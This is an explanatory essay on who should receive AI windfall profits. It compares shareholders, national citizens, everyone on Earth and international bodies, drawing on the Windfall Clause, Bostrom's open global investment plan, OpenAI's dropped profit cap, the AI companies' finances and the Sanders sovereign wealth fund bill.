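# Who should receive an AI windfall: shareholders, citizens, everyone on Earth or the United Nations

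## What an AI windfall is and how to compare its possible recipients

An AI windfall is profit or wealth from artificial intelligence large enough to be a noticeable share of everything the world produces in a year. No company has earned one yet. Economists and policy researchers discuss the possibility because AI systems may come to do much of the work that people now do for wages, and the income from that work would then go to whoever owns the systems. The main proposed recipients are the shareholders of the AI companies, the citizens of one country, every person on Earth, and an international body such as the United Nations.

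*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets the usual threshold for windfall profits. A company reaches it when its yearly income before tax is roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts gross world product at $128 trillion for 2026, which makes the threshold about $1.28 trillion. The threshold is only indicative, and it applies to each company separately. If ten companies each earned 0.5% of gross world product, none would reach it, even though their combined income would equal 5%.

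### How far today's profits are from a windfall

The two best-known developers of AI models are losing money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to the stock-market filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The swing came partly from computing power bought at short notice and at high prices, and partly from $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Even if all of Anthropic's revenue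 were profit, a year at the latest pace would bring in $68 billion, about a nineteenth of a windfall.

At present, the companies that sell AI equipment make the large profits. NVIDIA, which designs chips for AI data centres, reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026. Four such quarters would make $310 billion, or 0.24% of gross world product, so the company would have to quadruple its profits to reach the 1% line. Its operating income more than doubled over the past year, and two more years of such growth would bring it roughly to that level. Few companies of its size keep growing that fast, and NVIDIA may not.

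It is hard to measure how much of a company's profit comes from AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its cloud business, where demand for AI is strongest, contributed $11.12 billion of that. How much of the rest comes from AI is unclear, because the search business now uses AI too. O’Keefe and colleagues avoid the problem by counting all of a company's profits, whatever their source.

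### Who receives the money by default

Without any new policy, a company's profits benefit its shareholders and, through taxes, the citizens of the countries that manage to tax it. In its latest quarter NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, partly as cash dividends and partly by buying back its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the company. The profit that a company retains also benefits its owners, whether they are founders or people with a pension fund, because it raises the value of their shares. Taxes go to governments, which spend them mainly on their own voters, as Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the 2020 report, pointed out in a talk on the project.

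The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a different starting point, the common good principle, at the end of the book *Superintelligence*. In O'Keefe's paraphrase, the principle is that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. This rules out a future in which most people gain nothing, but it doesn't fix anyone's share or strictly require a payment. A defender of shareholders could accept the principle and argue that cheaper goods and better medicines will benefit everyone. O'Keefe, however, takes it to require a more even spread of resources than national taxation would give.

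### Four questions inside every proposal

A slogan such as "tax the AI companies and pay everyone a basic income" combines several decisions that are easier to consider separately.

Someone first has to capture the windfall. A state can tax profits, which requires power over the company. A company can donate shares, so that the new holder gains automatically as the company grows, or it can promise to hand over part of any future windfall. A body such as a finance ministry, an independent board of investors or a charity then has to manage the money until it is paid out. The recipient is whoever has the claim to the money. They can receive it as cash, as services such as schools and clinics, or as capital, meaning assets that produce income.

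The answers can be combined fairly freely. A government could take shares in AI companies, let an independent board manage them and pay the returns in cash to each of its citizens, as some proposals for an American fund suggest. The same arrangement could instead pay every person on Earth. The distinction between manager and recipient matters most for the United Nations, which might hold money on behalf of the world's people or spend it on its own programmes. People who say that "the UN should get it" don't always specify which of these very different proposals they mean.

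Most public debate has been about the form of the payment. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the main proposals by how much control over the capital itself each gives ordinary people. They set aside how a state raises the revenue. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots able to do essentially all human work.

| Form | What people get | Who controls the capital |
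|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash, without conditions | The owners, under laws that voters influence |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or services from a state-owned fund | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Assets of their own, such as shares | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Assets that the holder can physically shut down | Each person, directly |

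Universal basic services, where the state provides free food, housing and other necessities, are harder to classify. A public wealth fund can also pay for such services. Alaska's fund pays cash dividends, while Norway's supports public services.

Trammell and Ho think control matters because they worry about what happens once labour has lost its value. Workers can strike, and that threat may be part of why democracy and the welfare state developed alongside industry. People who live on a basic income and have nothing to withhold depend on the state's continued goodwill and its continued power over the companies. Shareholders are in a somewhat stronger position because they have a vote and still receive dividends if the company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho also give a strong counterargument, that rich countries already support the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour the market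 values little, and need not stop.

The state also need not hand out shares, since people could buy them with their basic income if they wanted to. The case for giving people capital directly is that many would save too little, that widespread ownership protects even those who don't care about it, and that a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

None of this identifies the recipients. In the schemes that Trammell and Ho compare, "the government" provides for "everyone", which therefore means the population of whichever state raised the money. The table puts a basic income for Americans in the same row as one for the world.

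### The Windfall Clause, step by step

The Windfall Clause, the subject of the 2020 report, is the most detailed plan for capturing a windfall without a tax. A company signs a binding contract, well before any windfall, to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. Each year it divides its worldwide profits before tax by gross world product. The result determines what it owes, using brackets like those of an income tax, where each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. O’Keefe and colleagues offer the following rates as an illustration; the dollar amounts are calculated for the world economy of 2026.

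| Profits as a share of gross world product | In 2026 dollars | Owed on profits in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $2.56 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, would owe nothing on the first $128 billion, 1% on the next $1,152 billion ($11.5 billion), and 20% on the remaining $1,280 billion ($256 billion). The total would be $267.5 billion, a little over a tenth of its profits, and the shareholders and the tax authorities would divide the rest.

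The 1% band exists so that companies and charities can practise with small sums. In 2020 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world whose estimated profits reached the band. Nvidia's profits are now well inside it. If Nvidia had signed such a promise, it would owe about $1.8 billion a year at its latest rate of profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company would have reason to sign because the promise costs little at the time, when a windfall is improbable and distant, but earns immediate goodwill from employees, customers and governments. They use the same reasoning to argue that American corporate law permits the promise. In their view, courts should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it, as they would with stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was valued at $100 million, it granted its chief executive options that later yielded over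 $5.3 billion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that investors might still prefer a rival that had promised nothing. They tentatively suggest letting the company pay in shares that rank behind those of new investors.

The argument that signing costs a company little holds only for a limited time, as "The Windfall Clause" also acknowledges, because a company that can see a windfall coming has much more to lose. With one chipmaker's profits doubling in a year, the promise is already more expensive than it was in 2020.

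O'Keefe and colleagues want the distribution of the money to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, and they call a global scope "a sensible default assumption" that politics might obstruct. Within that scope, they ask whether each state should get an equal share, whether each person should, or whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner. They deliberately leave the choice to later work, though it greatly affects how much money there would be per person in each country. If the $267.5 billion were split equally among the 193 member states of the United Nations, each would get about $1.4 billion. That is nearly $140,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has some 10,000 people, and less than a dollar per person in India. An equal split by person would give everyone in both countries about $32.

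### The objection that the Clause comes too late

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object to the timing. They argue that a company with profits above 1% of world output would already hold more power than any company in modern history. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. A company several times larger might get the contract overturned, or ignore it. Alternatively, governments would split up or nationalise the company long before the higher rates applied.

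These two predictions have different implications for the Clause. If governments remain strong enough to break up the company, they are strong enough to tax it or enforce its contract, and the Clause is at worst redundant. The danger is that no government will be strong enough to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a signatory would be among the most powerful agents in the world and might evade its obligations. They suggest using courts with far-reaching jurisdiction and giving an ownership stake to the charities that distribute the money, but they don't claim that this would be enough.

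Huang and Manning understate how much the Clause would yield. They write that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but it would actually donate 1.81% of world output, which is 18% of the profits, or about $2.3 trillion in 2026 dollars. Their main point still holds, because the company would keep 82% of its profits before tax and the power that comes with them.

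CIP instead recommends "predistribution", which means spreading the means of earning from AI before the fortunes exist. Examples include giving more people shares in AI companies, pooling computing power between countries and steering AI towards tools that make workers more capable. The first is close to universal basic capital. A share acquired early needs no trigger, and its holder doesn't have to wait for a giant company to keep its word. But somebody must still decide who gets the shares, and that choice is no easier for being made earlier.

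### Four tests for a recipient

The same tests can be applied to all four candidates. The first is arbitrariness, which means checking whether there is a good reason to draw the group's boundary where it is. Suppose every American receives a dividend from AI profits. A retired bus driver in Detroit gets a cheque and one across the river in Windsor, Canada, gets nothing, though neither did more than the other to build AI. Supporters of the dividend should be able to justify excluding the Canadian, and they may have a good reason, such as the taxes Americans paid for research.

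Waste is money lost before it reaches the recipient. If a fund sends $100 to a rural clinic, and banks take $5, administrators $10 and a corrupt official $15, the clinic gets $70. A payment that arrives in full can still do very little good, because the marginal value of money (how much one more dollar improves a person's life) falls as the person gets richer. A millionaire who receives the full $100 may benefit less than people would from the clinic's $70.

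A plan is feasible if someone has both the power and the will to carry it out. The United States Congress can tax a company in California, but Kenya's parliament can't tax most of that company's profits, however strong Kenyans' claim to a share of them. It would need the agreement of the US government or the company.

Fairness concerns what each person is owed, which is a separate question from whether the boundaries of the recipient group are arbitrary. Suppose an investor put savings into an AI company when it might well have failed, while a translator's published work helped to train the company's models and she then lost most of her customers to them. An equal payment to every human being would exclude nobody, so it would easily pass the test of arbitrariness. But it would give the investor and the translator the same amount as someone who had risked nothing and lost nothing, and both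 could reasonably complain.

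## Shareholders keep the gains

Investors who backed an AI company when it might have failed have the most familiar claim to its profits. Shareholders are covering the current losses of OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company had gone bankrupt, nobody else would have offered to share the loss. In the shareholders' view, people who now claim part of the gains want to change the terms of a bet after it has paid off.

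Investors also fund AI development because they expect to profit from it. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its stock-market listing and an accompanying private sale of shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If investors expected a state to take the gains from every success, they would ask for better terms or put their money elsewhere, and everyone would wait longer for whatever the technology can do.

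Defenders of shareholders also worry that if the ownership of a windfall were open to dispute, governments, founders and rival companies would all have reason to fight over it. Under settled property rights, each knows in advance what it will get. The necessary law already exists. Directors pay out profits under company law, courts enforce it, and tax authorities collect the public's share. Some philosophers add that people are entitled to whatever they acquire through free exchange, however unequal the result.

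### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, turns these arguments into a plan. He describes it as close to the status quo. The main changes are that more people around the world would own shares in the companies that build AGI, and governments would find it harder to seize those companies. He doesn't claim great confidence in the plan and offers it mainly for comparison with the alternatives.

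In his main example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells its shares on a stock exchange. (He also allows for several competing companies, which is closer to the present, and doesn't favour either version.) Anyone in the world with some savings and a brokerage account can buy shares. So can foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would hold a significant part, and states, religious organisations or charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

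The shares come in classes with different voting power. Every share has the same claim on profits, but, to use illustrative numbers, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the holders of that 1% would receive 1% of the profits and cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom suggests that everyone might be able to buy Class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders and other key parties could hold Class C. He would prefer both money and votes to be widely spread.

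Much of the plan concerns expropriation, which means a government taking the company or its profits. AGI Corp could place some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that no single state could seize everything. Governments could promise to respect its ownership, preferably in laws and treaties. Bostrom also considers giving each country in a group a cryptographic key and having the company's American data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. If two-thirds of the group thought that the American government had expropriated the company, they could shut the data centres down. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that.

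He puts more weight on self-interest. Politicians and wealthy families who own part of the company would lose money if a state seized it, so they would resist. Multinational companies that build something expensive in a country with weak courts take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. Similarly, a Chinese fund that owned part of the leading American company would share in its success, so China might feel a little less pressure to race against it or sabotage it.

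The host state would still tax the profits, and other states would tax their own residents' dividends and capital gains. The host could also regulate the company and stop it from releasing a dangerous product. It would give up the option of nationalising the company, forcing foreigners to sell their shares or imposing punitive taxes. Rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation, but Bostrom said in an exchange with readers that the plan would allow an extra tax of, say, 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

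### Why not a state or international project

Bostrom compares his plan with three public alternatives: the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the European physics laboratory run jointly by its member governments; and Intelsat, a satellite network in which member countries owned shares. The table also uses a summary on the online forum LessWrong that contains judgements where Bostrom gives none.

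| Model | Who shares in the gains | Who pays | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors anywhere and the host government | Mostly private investors | Months |
| "Manhattan Project" | The host government | The host government | Years |
| "CERN" | Member governments | Member governments | Years |
| "Intelsat" | Governments that invest | Governments that invest | Years |

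A national project would exclude everyone outside the country, and Americans are only about 4.2% of the world's population. It would also give a security service control of a very powerful technology. Allies could not rely on promises of a share. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the Second World War, but Congress ended it with the McMahon Act in 1946. Bostrom concludes that foreigners would be safer as shareholders than as parties to a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

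He supports the claim about inclusion with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If instead every American owned an equal part of an AI project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, so ownership of the project would be more unequal worldwide than share ownership is.

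Other measures give the opposite result. In the equal American project, the top 1% of the world's population would all be Americans, roughly a quarter of the country, and would own about 24% of the total. Under open investment the top 1% would probably own about half, because the richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth and shares are more concentrated than wealth overall. Open investment therefore gives more to those at the very top, even though it leaves fewer people with nothing. Taxes would narrow the gap in both cases, though mostly for the citizens of countries that can collect them.

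Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI would be fairer between countries, but he doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or work as fast as a company. Intelsat is closer to his own plan, because its members invested money, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. He concedes that foreign governments might prefer a project like Intelsat, because an official project might seem more legitimate to them than an American corporation, and the United States would not be taxing their share of the profits.

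Some critics doubt that any government can credibly promise to leave the profits with shareholders. China restricts foreign investment and tightly controls its own companies, and the United States might break its word once the sums became enormous. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American financial products such as bonds, which implies that they trust the country to honour its commitments. But a government is much less tempted to stop paying interest on its debts than it would be to take a trillion dollars of yearly profit.

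### Who the shareholders are

Two holders own more than half of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that appoints the board, has 26%, and Microsoft has 27%, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Staff and other investors own the remaining 47%.

The public could not buy shares in Anthropic directly until November 2026, when investors bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares made up about 8% of the company. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares. The seven founders together held 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

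Anthropic separates claims on profits from votes, as in Bostrom's example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Someone who bought shares in the offering therefore has a claim on the profits but almost no influence, whereas Bostrom's ideal is for votes to be widely spread.

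Suppose Anthropic earned $1.28 trillion in a year, the threshold for a windfall, and paid the 21% US federal corporate tax on all of it. If its ownership were the same as in November 2026, and ignoring other taxes, the profit would belong to the following holders, partly as a claim on money the company retained.

| Holder | Share of the company | Part of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Tax only | $269 billion |
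| Amazon | 14.6% | $148 billion |
| Google | 13.4% | $136 billion |
| The seven founders | 12.6% | $127 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | $85 billion |
| Staff, earlier investors and others | About 51% | $515 billion |

Each share that cost $83 in November would earn about $75 a year, or somewhat less once Amazon's loans and employees' options were converted into new shares. A family that bought 100 shares for $8,300 would have a claim to about $7,500 a year, close to a basic income.

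Many families could not have done that. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, reports that in 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares and about a quarter had no wealth or more debts than assets. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, compared with about 35% of all wealth, by Bostrom's figures. Millions of people own a little of Anthropic indirectly because their pension or index funds hold Amazon and Google, but the rich own most of those two companies as well.

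Foreign investors already own some of the shares. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Singaporeans may benefit through their government even if they own no shares. For Kenyans to benefit the same way, Kenya would need a fund with enough money to buy in. The total foreign stake in either company is unclear.

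### How OpenAI dropped its cap

OpenAI once capped investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the charity that controlled the company. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that the plan was to pay the investors from a small part of an enormous fortune and distribute the rest as a universal basic income. He thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be.

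At the end of 2024 OpenAI said it wanted a more ordinary structure. One investor had told a reporter that there was a lot of talk about a change "so we're not capped on our upside". The company completed the change in 2025, and the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a fixed stake instead of the right to all returns above the cap.

Whether this was a bad trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, and the company had to pay investors in full before the charity got anything. If total payouts were $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under the old rule, while its 26% stake would now bring it $260 billion. If payouts were $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the old rule and would now get $2.6 trillion. The charity would get the same amount under either arrangement if payouts were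 about $1.35 trillion. It gave up most of its claim to a windfall in return for a larger share of smaller payouts.

The foundation nonetheless held shares and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made grants of about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The restructuring took place only in the autumn, and shares are harder to give away than cash, so the ratio may rise.

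Investors need some prospect of profit, but OpenAI's early backers did not need an unlimited one. They invested knowing that they could never earn more than 100 times their stake. Later investors supplied far larger sums and pressed OpenAI to remove the cap, which suggests that a cap does make money harder to raise when rivals have none. A cap on every company would remove that disadvantage, but only a government could impose it.

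### Luck and access

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, had a personal objection to Bostrom's plan. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to encourage a technology that might kill everyone. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An early stake would have grown 300-fold in value, even if new shares had diluted it by four-fifths. Dai finds it hard to accept that founders and early investors should receive such rewards for what he regards as making the world more dangerous.

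Bostrom replied that our economy rarely ties financial reward to a person's effect on such risks, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules. He would rather express disapproval through blame or through higher taxes on everyone with very large gains. Another reader suggested legal liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, which would charge companies for the dangers they create. That could discourage future recklessness, but it would not take away fortunes people have already made.

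Dai's story also shows how some people came to own Anthropic shares early. By his account, the company had invited a number of people from the circles around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A nurse with the same savings and the same opinion of the company would not have been invited. By November 2026, when she could first buy shares directly, the company was worth about 1,500 times as much. She could have bought shares in Amazon or Google instead, which together had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on Anthropic at the offer price, but that gain was small relative to the size of the two companies.

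Even skilled investors depend on luck. Alexander recalls that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM's shareholders and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo's, although both companies must have looked like sensible bets. Defenders of shareholders can answer that every investment is partly luck, and that the rare winners pay for many losers. This is a good defence of ordinary venture capital, where a fund might lose money on thirty companies and earn it all back on one. It is weaker when the prize is a noticeable share of world output, because nobody needed the prospect of that much money to invest.

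Exclusion is a more serious problem than luck, because an unlucky investor at least had a chance. People without savings can't buy shares, and saving will be even harder if AI lowers their wages. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American state project or a privately held company. That is a fair defence against those two, but not against a proposal to leave the companies in private hands and give everyone some of the shares. OpenAI itself has proposed a public wealth fund.

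### Whether the inequality would become permanent

At present, people who own nothing can still earn a living, and a few of them become rich. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which Alexander summarised and answered, argued that AI could end this. If AI did all the work, including starting companies, nobody could rise by talent or effort. If everyone had an equally good AI to manage their investments, all fortunes would grow at about the same rate, so the rich would stay ahead by the same proportion. States would also have less reason to redistribute wealth, because their strength would no longer depend on educated and productive citizens. Even if everyone lived comfortably, their place in society would depend on what their family owned when AI took over the work.

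Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, accumulating capital tended to lower the return on it and raise wages. When workshop owners buy more hammers than their workers can use, each extra hammer earns less, and the workers earn more. If robots can use the hammers, capital can keep earning a good return however much of it there is.

Inequality would then depend on how much people save and what returns they earn. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap could keep growing. If one family earns 7% a year and another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio between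 their fortunes doubles about every 37 years.

People of modest means also tend to own the wrong assets. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy. Private companies, whose shares small savers usually can't buy, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic's listing is an exception to this trend, but most of the growth in its value came before it listed.

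The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this future requires extreme assumptions. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he argues that workers' share of income falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly, leaving no task in which humans have an advantage, or if capital accumulates without limit. The second case requires the return on capital to stay high enough forever to replace equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete, and still give savers something for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress in AI works against this, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable.

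Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could well rise, even to 60% or 70%, and then stop. Workers would still earn wages and could still save. His objection weakens the claim that inequality must become total, but it is less reassuring about a windfall. If capital's share rose from 40% to 70%, wages would fall from 60% of all income to 30%, and a family with no shares would be worse off unless the economy had grown enough to make up the difference.

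Alexander lists eight reasons for doubt, several of them deliberately far-fetched, such as rich people dividing their fortunes among thousands of children. The most plausible is that voters who accept great fortunes for the sake of economic growth might feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and could tax them until the gap closed. He also notes that early savers would do well. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, so the widest gap might eventually be between generations.

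Both sides assume that shareholders' claims will still be honored. The essay *on owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive such an upheaval. If that is right, today's shareholders won't become a permanent aristocracy, but the secure property that Bostrom's plan depends on will disappear too.

### Taxes, index funds and pledges

Taxes are the most powerful of the three remedies, and the case for shareholders is compatible with them up to a point. Trammell and Patel go further than Bostrom. They think that once AI can replace labour, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

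Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as the economy needs them. Suppose savers insist on 4% a year after tax. With a 50% tax, an investment has to earn 8% before tax to be worthwhile, so nobody builds the factory that would have earned 6%. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages. This is a strong argument against a general tax on capital, but a weaker one against a tax on profits above some very high threshold, because investors who would have been content with ten times their money will mostly invest anyway.

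Index funds own a small piece of every large listed company, so their investors don't have to pick the winner. Alexander recommends them because the gains may be so large that it would be foolish to risk missing them. They suit a teacher with a pension, but do nothing for the 42% of Americans without shares. They also buy most AI companies only after the early growth is over, and they concentrate power, because the fund managers vote on behalf of their customers. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies.

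The remaining argument for letting shareholders keep the gains is that they may give them away. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and it matches employees' donations of stock by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That is about $4.50 a year for each person on Earth.

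The founders' pledge and the fund together cover about 15% of Anthropic. The charities would have a claim to about $153 billion a year if they had kept their shares and the company reached the windfall threshold. On paper, that is more than the $11.5 billion that the Windfall Clause, the most detailed proposal in the field, would require from the same profit.

A company could not withdraw from the Clause, whereas Anthropic describes its founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable in its stock-market filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge's value also moves with the share price. Less than a month before the listing, it was nearly $80 billion.

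In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander treats even revocable promises as reassuring, such as the pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give at least 10% of his wealth to people who have less. Alexander jokes that if the owners of AI ended up with whole galaxies, the worst that could happen to anyone else would be to own a moon in one of them. Bostrom similarly calculates that if one owner of a thousand galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, every living person would receive ten solar systems.

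One donor who kept a promise would be enough with fortunes on that scale, but with a windfall of 1% or 2% of world output, the outcome depends on many donors, how much they give and whom they help. OpenAI's cap lasted only until investors wanted more, even though it was part of the company's legal structure and so much more binding than a founder's pledge.

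## Every citizen of one country gets a share

A government can tax would-be donors instead of waiting for them to keep their promises. Most rich countries already have the names and bank details of their taxpayers and pensioners, so they could pay a national dividend without building many new systems. Voters can also hold a government to the payment, because everyone who expected a cheque would notice if the finance minister spent the money on something else.

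Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggests in an early blog post, *American Equity*, that people who owned something like a share in their country would all want it to succeed and would find it easier to accept automation.

Supporters also point out that people bear some of the costs of AI where they live. *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, says that new data centres have raised household electricity prices in the United States. This argument for a national dividend is weaker than it seems, because the costs don't follow national borders. A family near a cluster of data centres may pay more for power while a family a thousand miles away pays nothing extra, and a translator in Spain can lose customers to an American model. If the money were compensation for such costs, some should go to particular counties and some abroad. The better argument for a national dividend is that a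 state can collect the money and deliver it.

### Altman's earlier plans

In his blog post, Altman proposed giving every adult US citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per person and rise until they totaled between 10% and 20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. If the country produced $180,000 per person, 10% of GDP would be $18,000 per inhabitant, and more per adult. He compared the idea to the Homestead Acts, under which the United States gave farmland to settlers.

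Altman's 2021 plan, the American Equity Fund, had a clearer source of money. Every company above a certain value, whether or not it worked on AI, would pay 2.5% of its market value into the fund each year, and the fund would make yearly payments to Americans. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion a year. MIT Technology Review's newsletter, The Algorithm, calls this a more radical version of his current proposal.

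### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most detailed current plan in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require AI companies to pay a tax in shares, which would give a public fund half of each company.

The shares must be new ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, rather than transfer 50 of the existing ones. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares for $8,300 in the public offering would have a stake worth about $4,150, if the company's total value was the same as at the offer price. Whenever the company later issued shares, for instance to pay its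 staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, so it would get half of the votes and half of the profits. That is enough to block a decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but not to pass one alone. Anthropic would presumably need to create a second special voting share to match the founders' share, and it is unclear how the two would divide that power.

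A company would owe the tax once its AI business took in more than $200 million in a year, which is only slightly more than Anthropic's revenue on an average day. The definition of an AI business covers AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and any AI model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust as training methods improved. Because liability depends on revenue rather than profit, the bill would apply to companies that are losing money and to many that will never come close to a windfall.

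Probably the least workable part of the bill is the requirement that companies such as Google, which earn money from AI and from other things, separate the two within 90 days. The fund would then take half of the AI business only. The AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company, lend to one, form a joint venture with one or belong to one. Read literally, this would stop Amazon from keeping its stake in Anthropic and Microsoft from keeping its stake in OpenAI, unless they moved the shares into separate AI companies. Ninety days is also very little time for Google to divide its engineers and data centres between AI and search, because its search engine also runs on AI.

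Sanders anticipated some attempts at evasion. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if most of its shareholders stayed the same, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in America. Companies with substantial operations in their new country would be an exception. A company that underpaid would owe shares as if the rate were 60%.

### Who would run the fund

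A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Others would need experience in managing large funds, in AI or in privacy. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for those companies for five years after leaving the commission.

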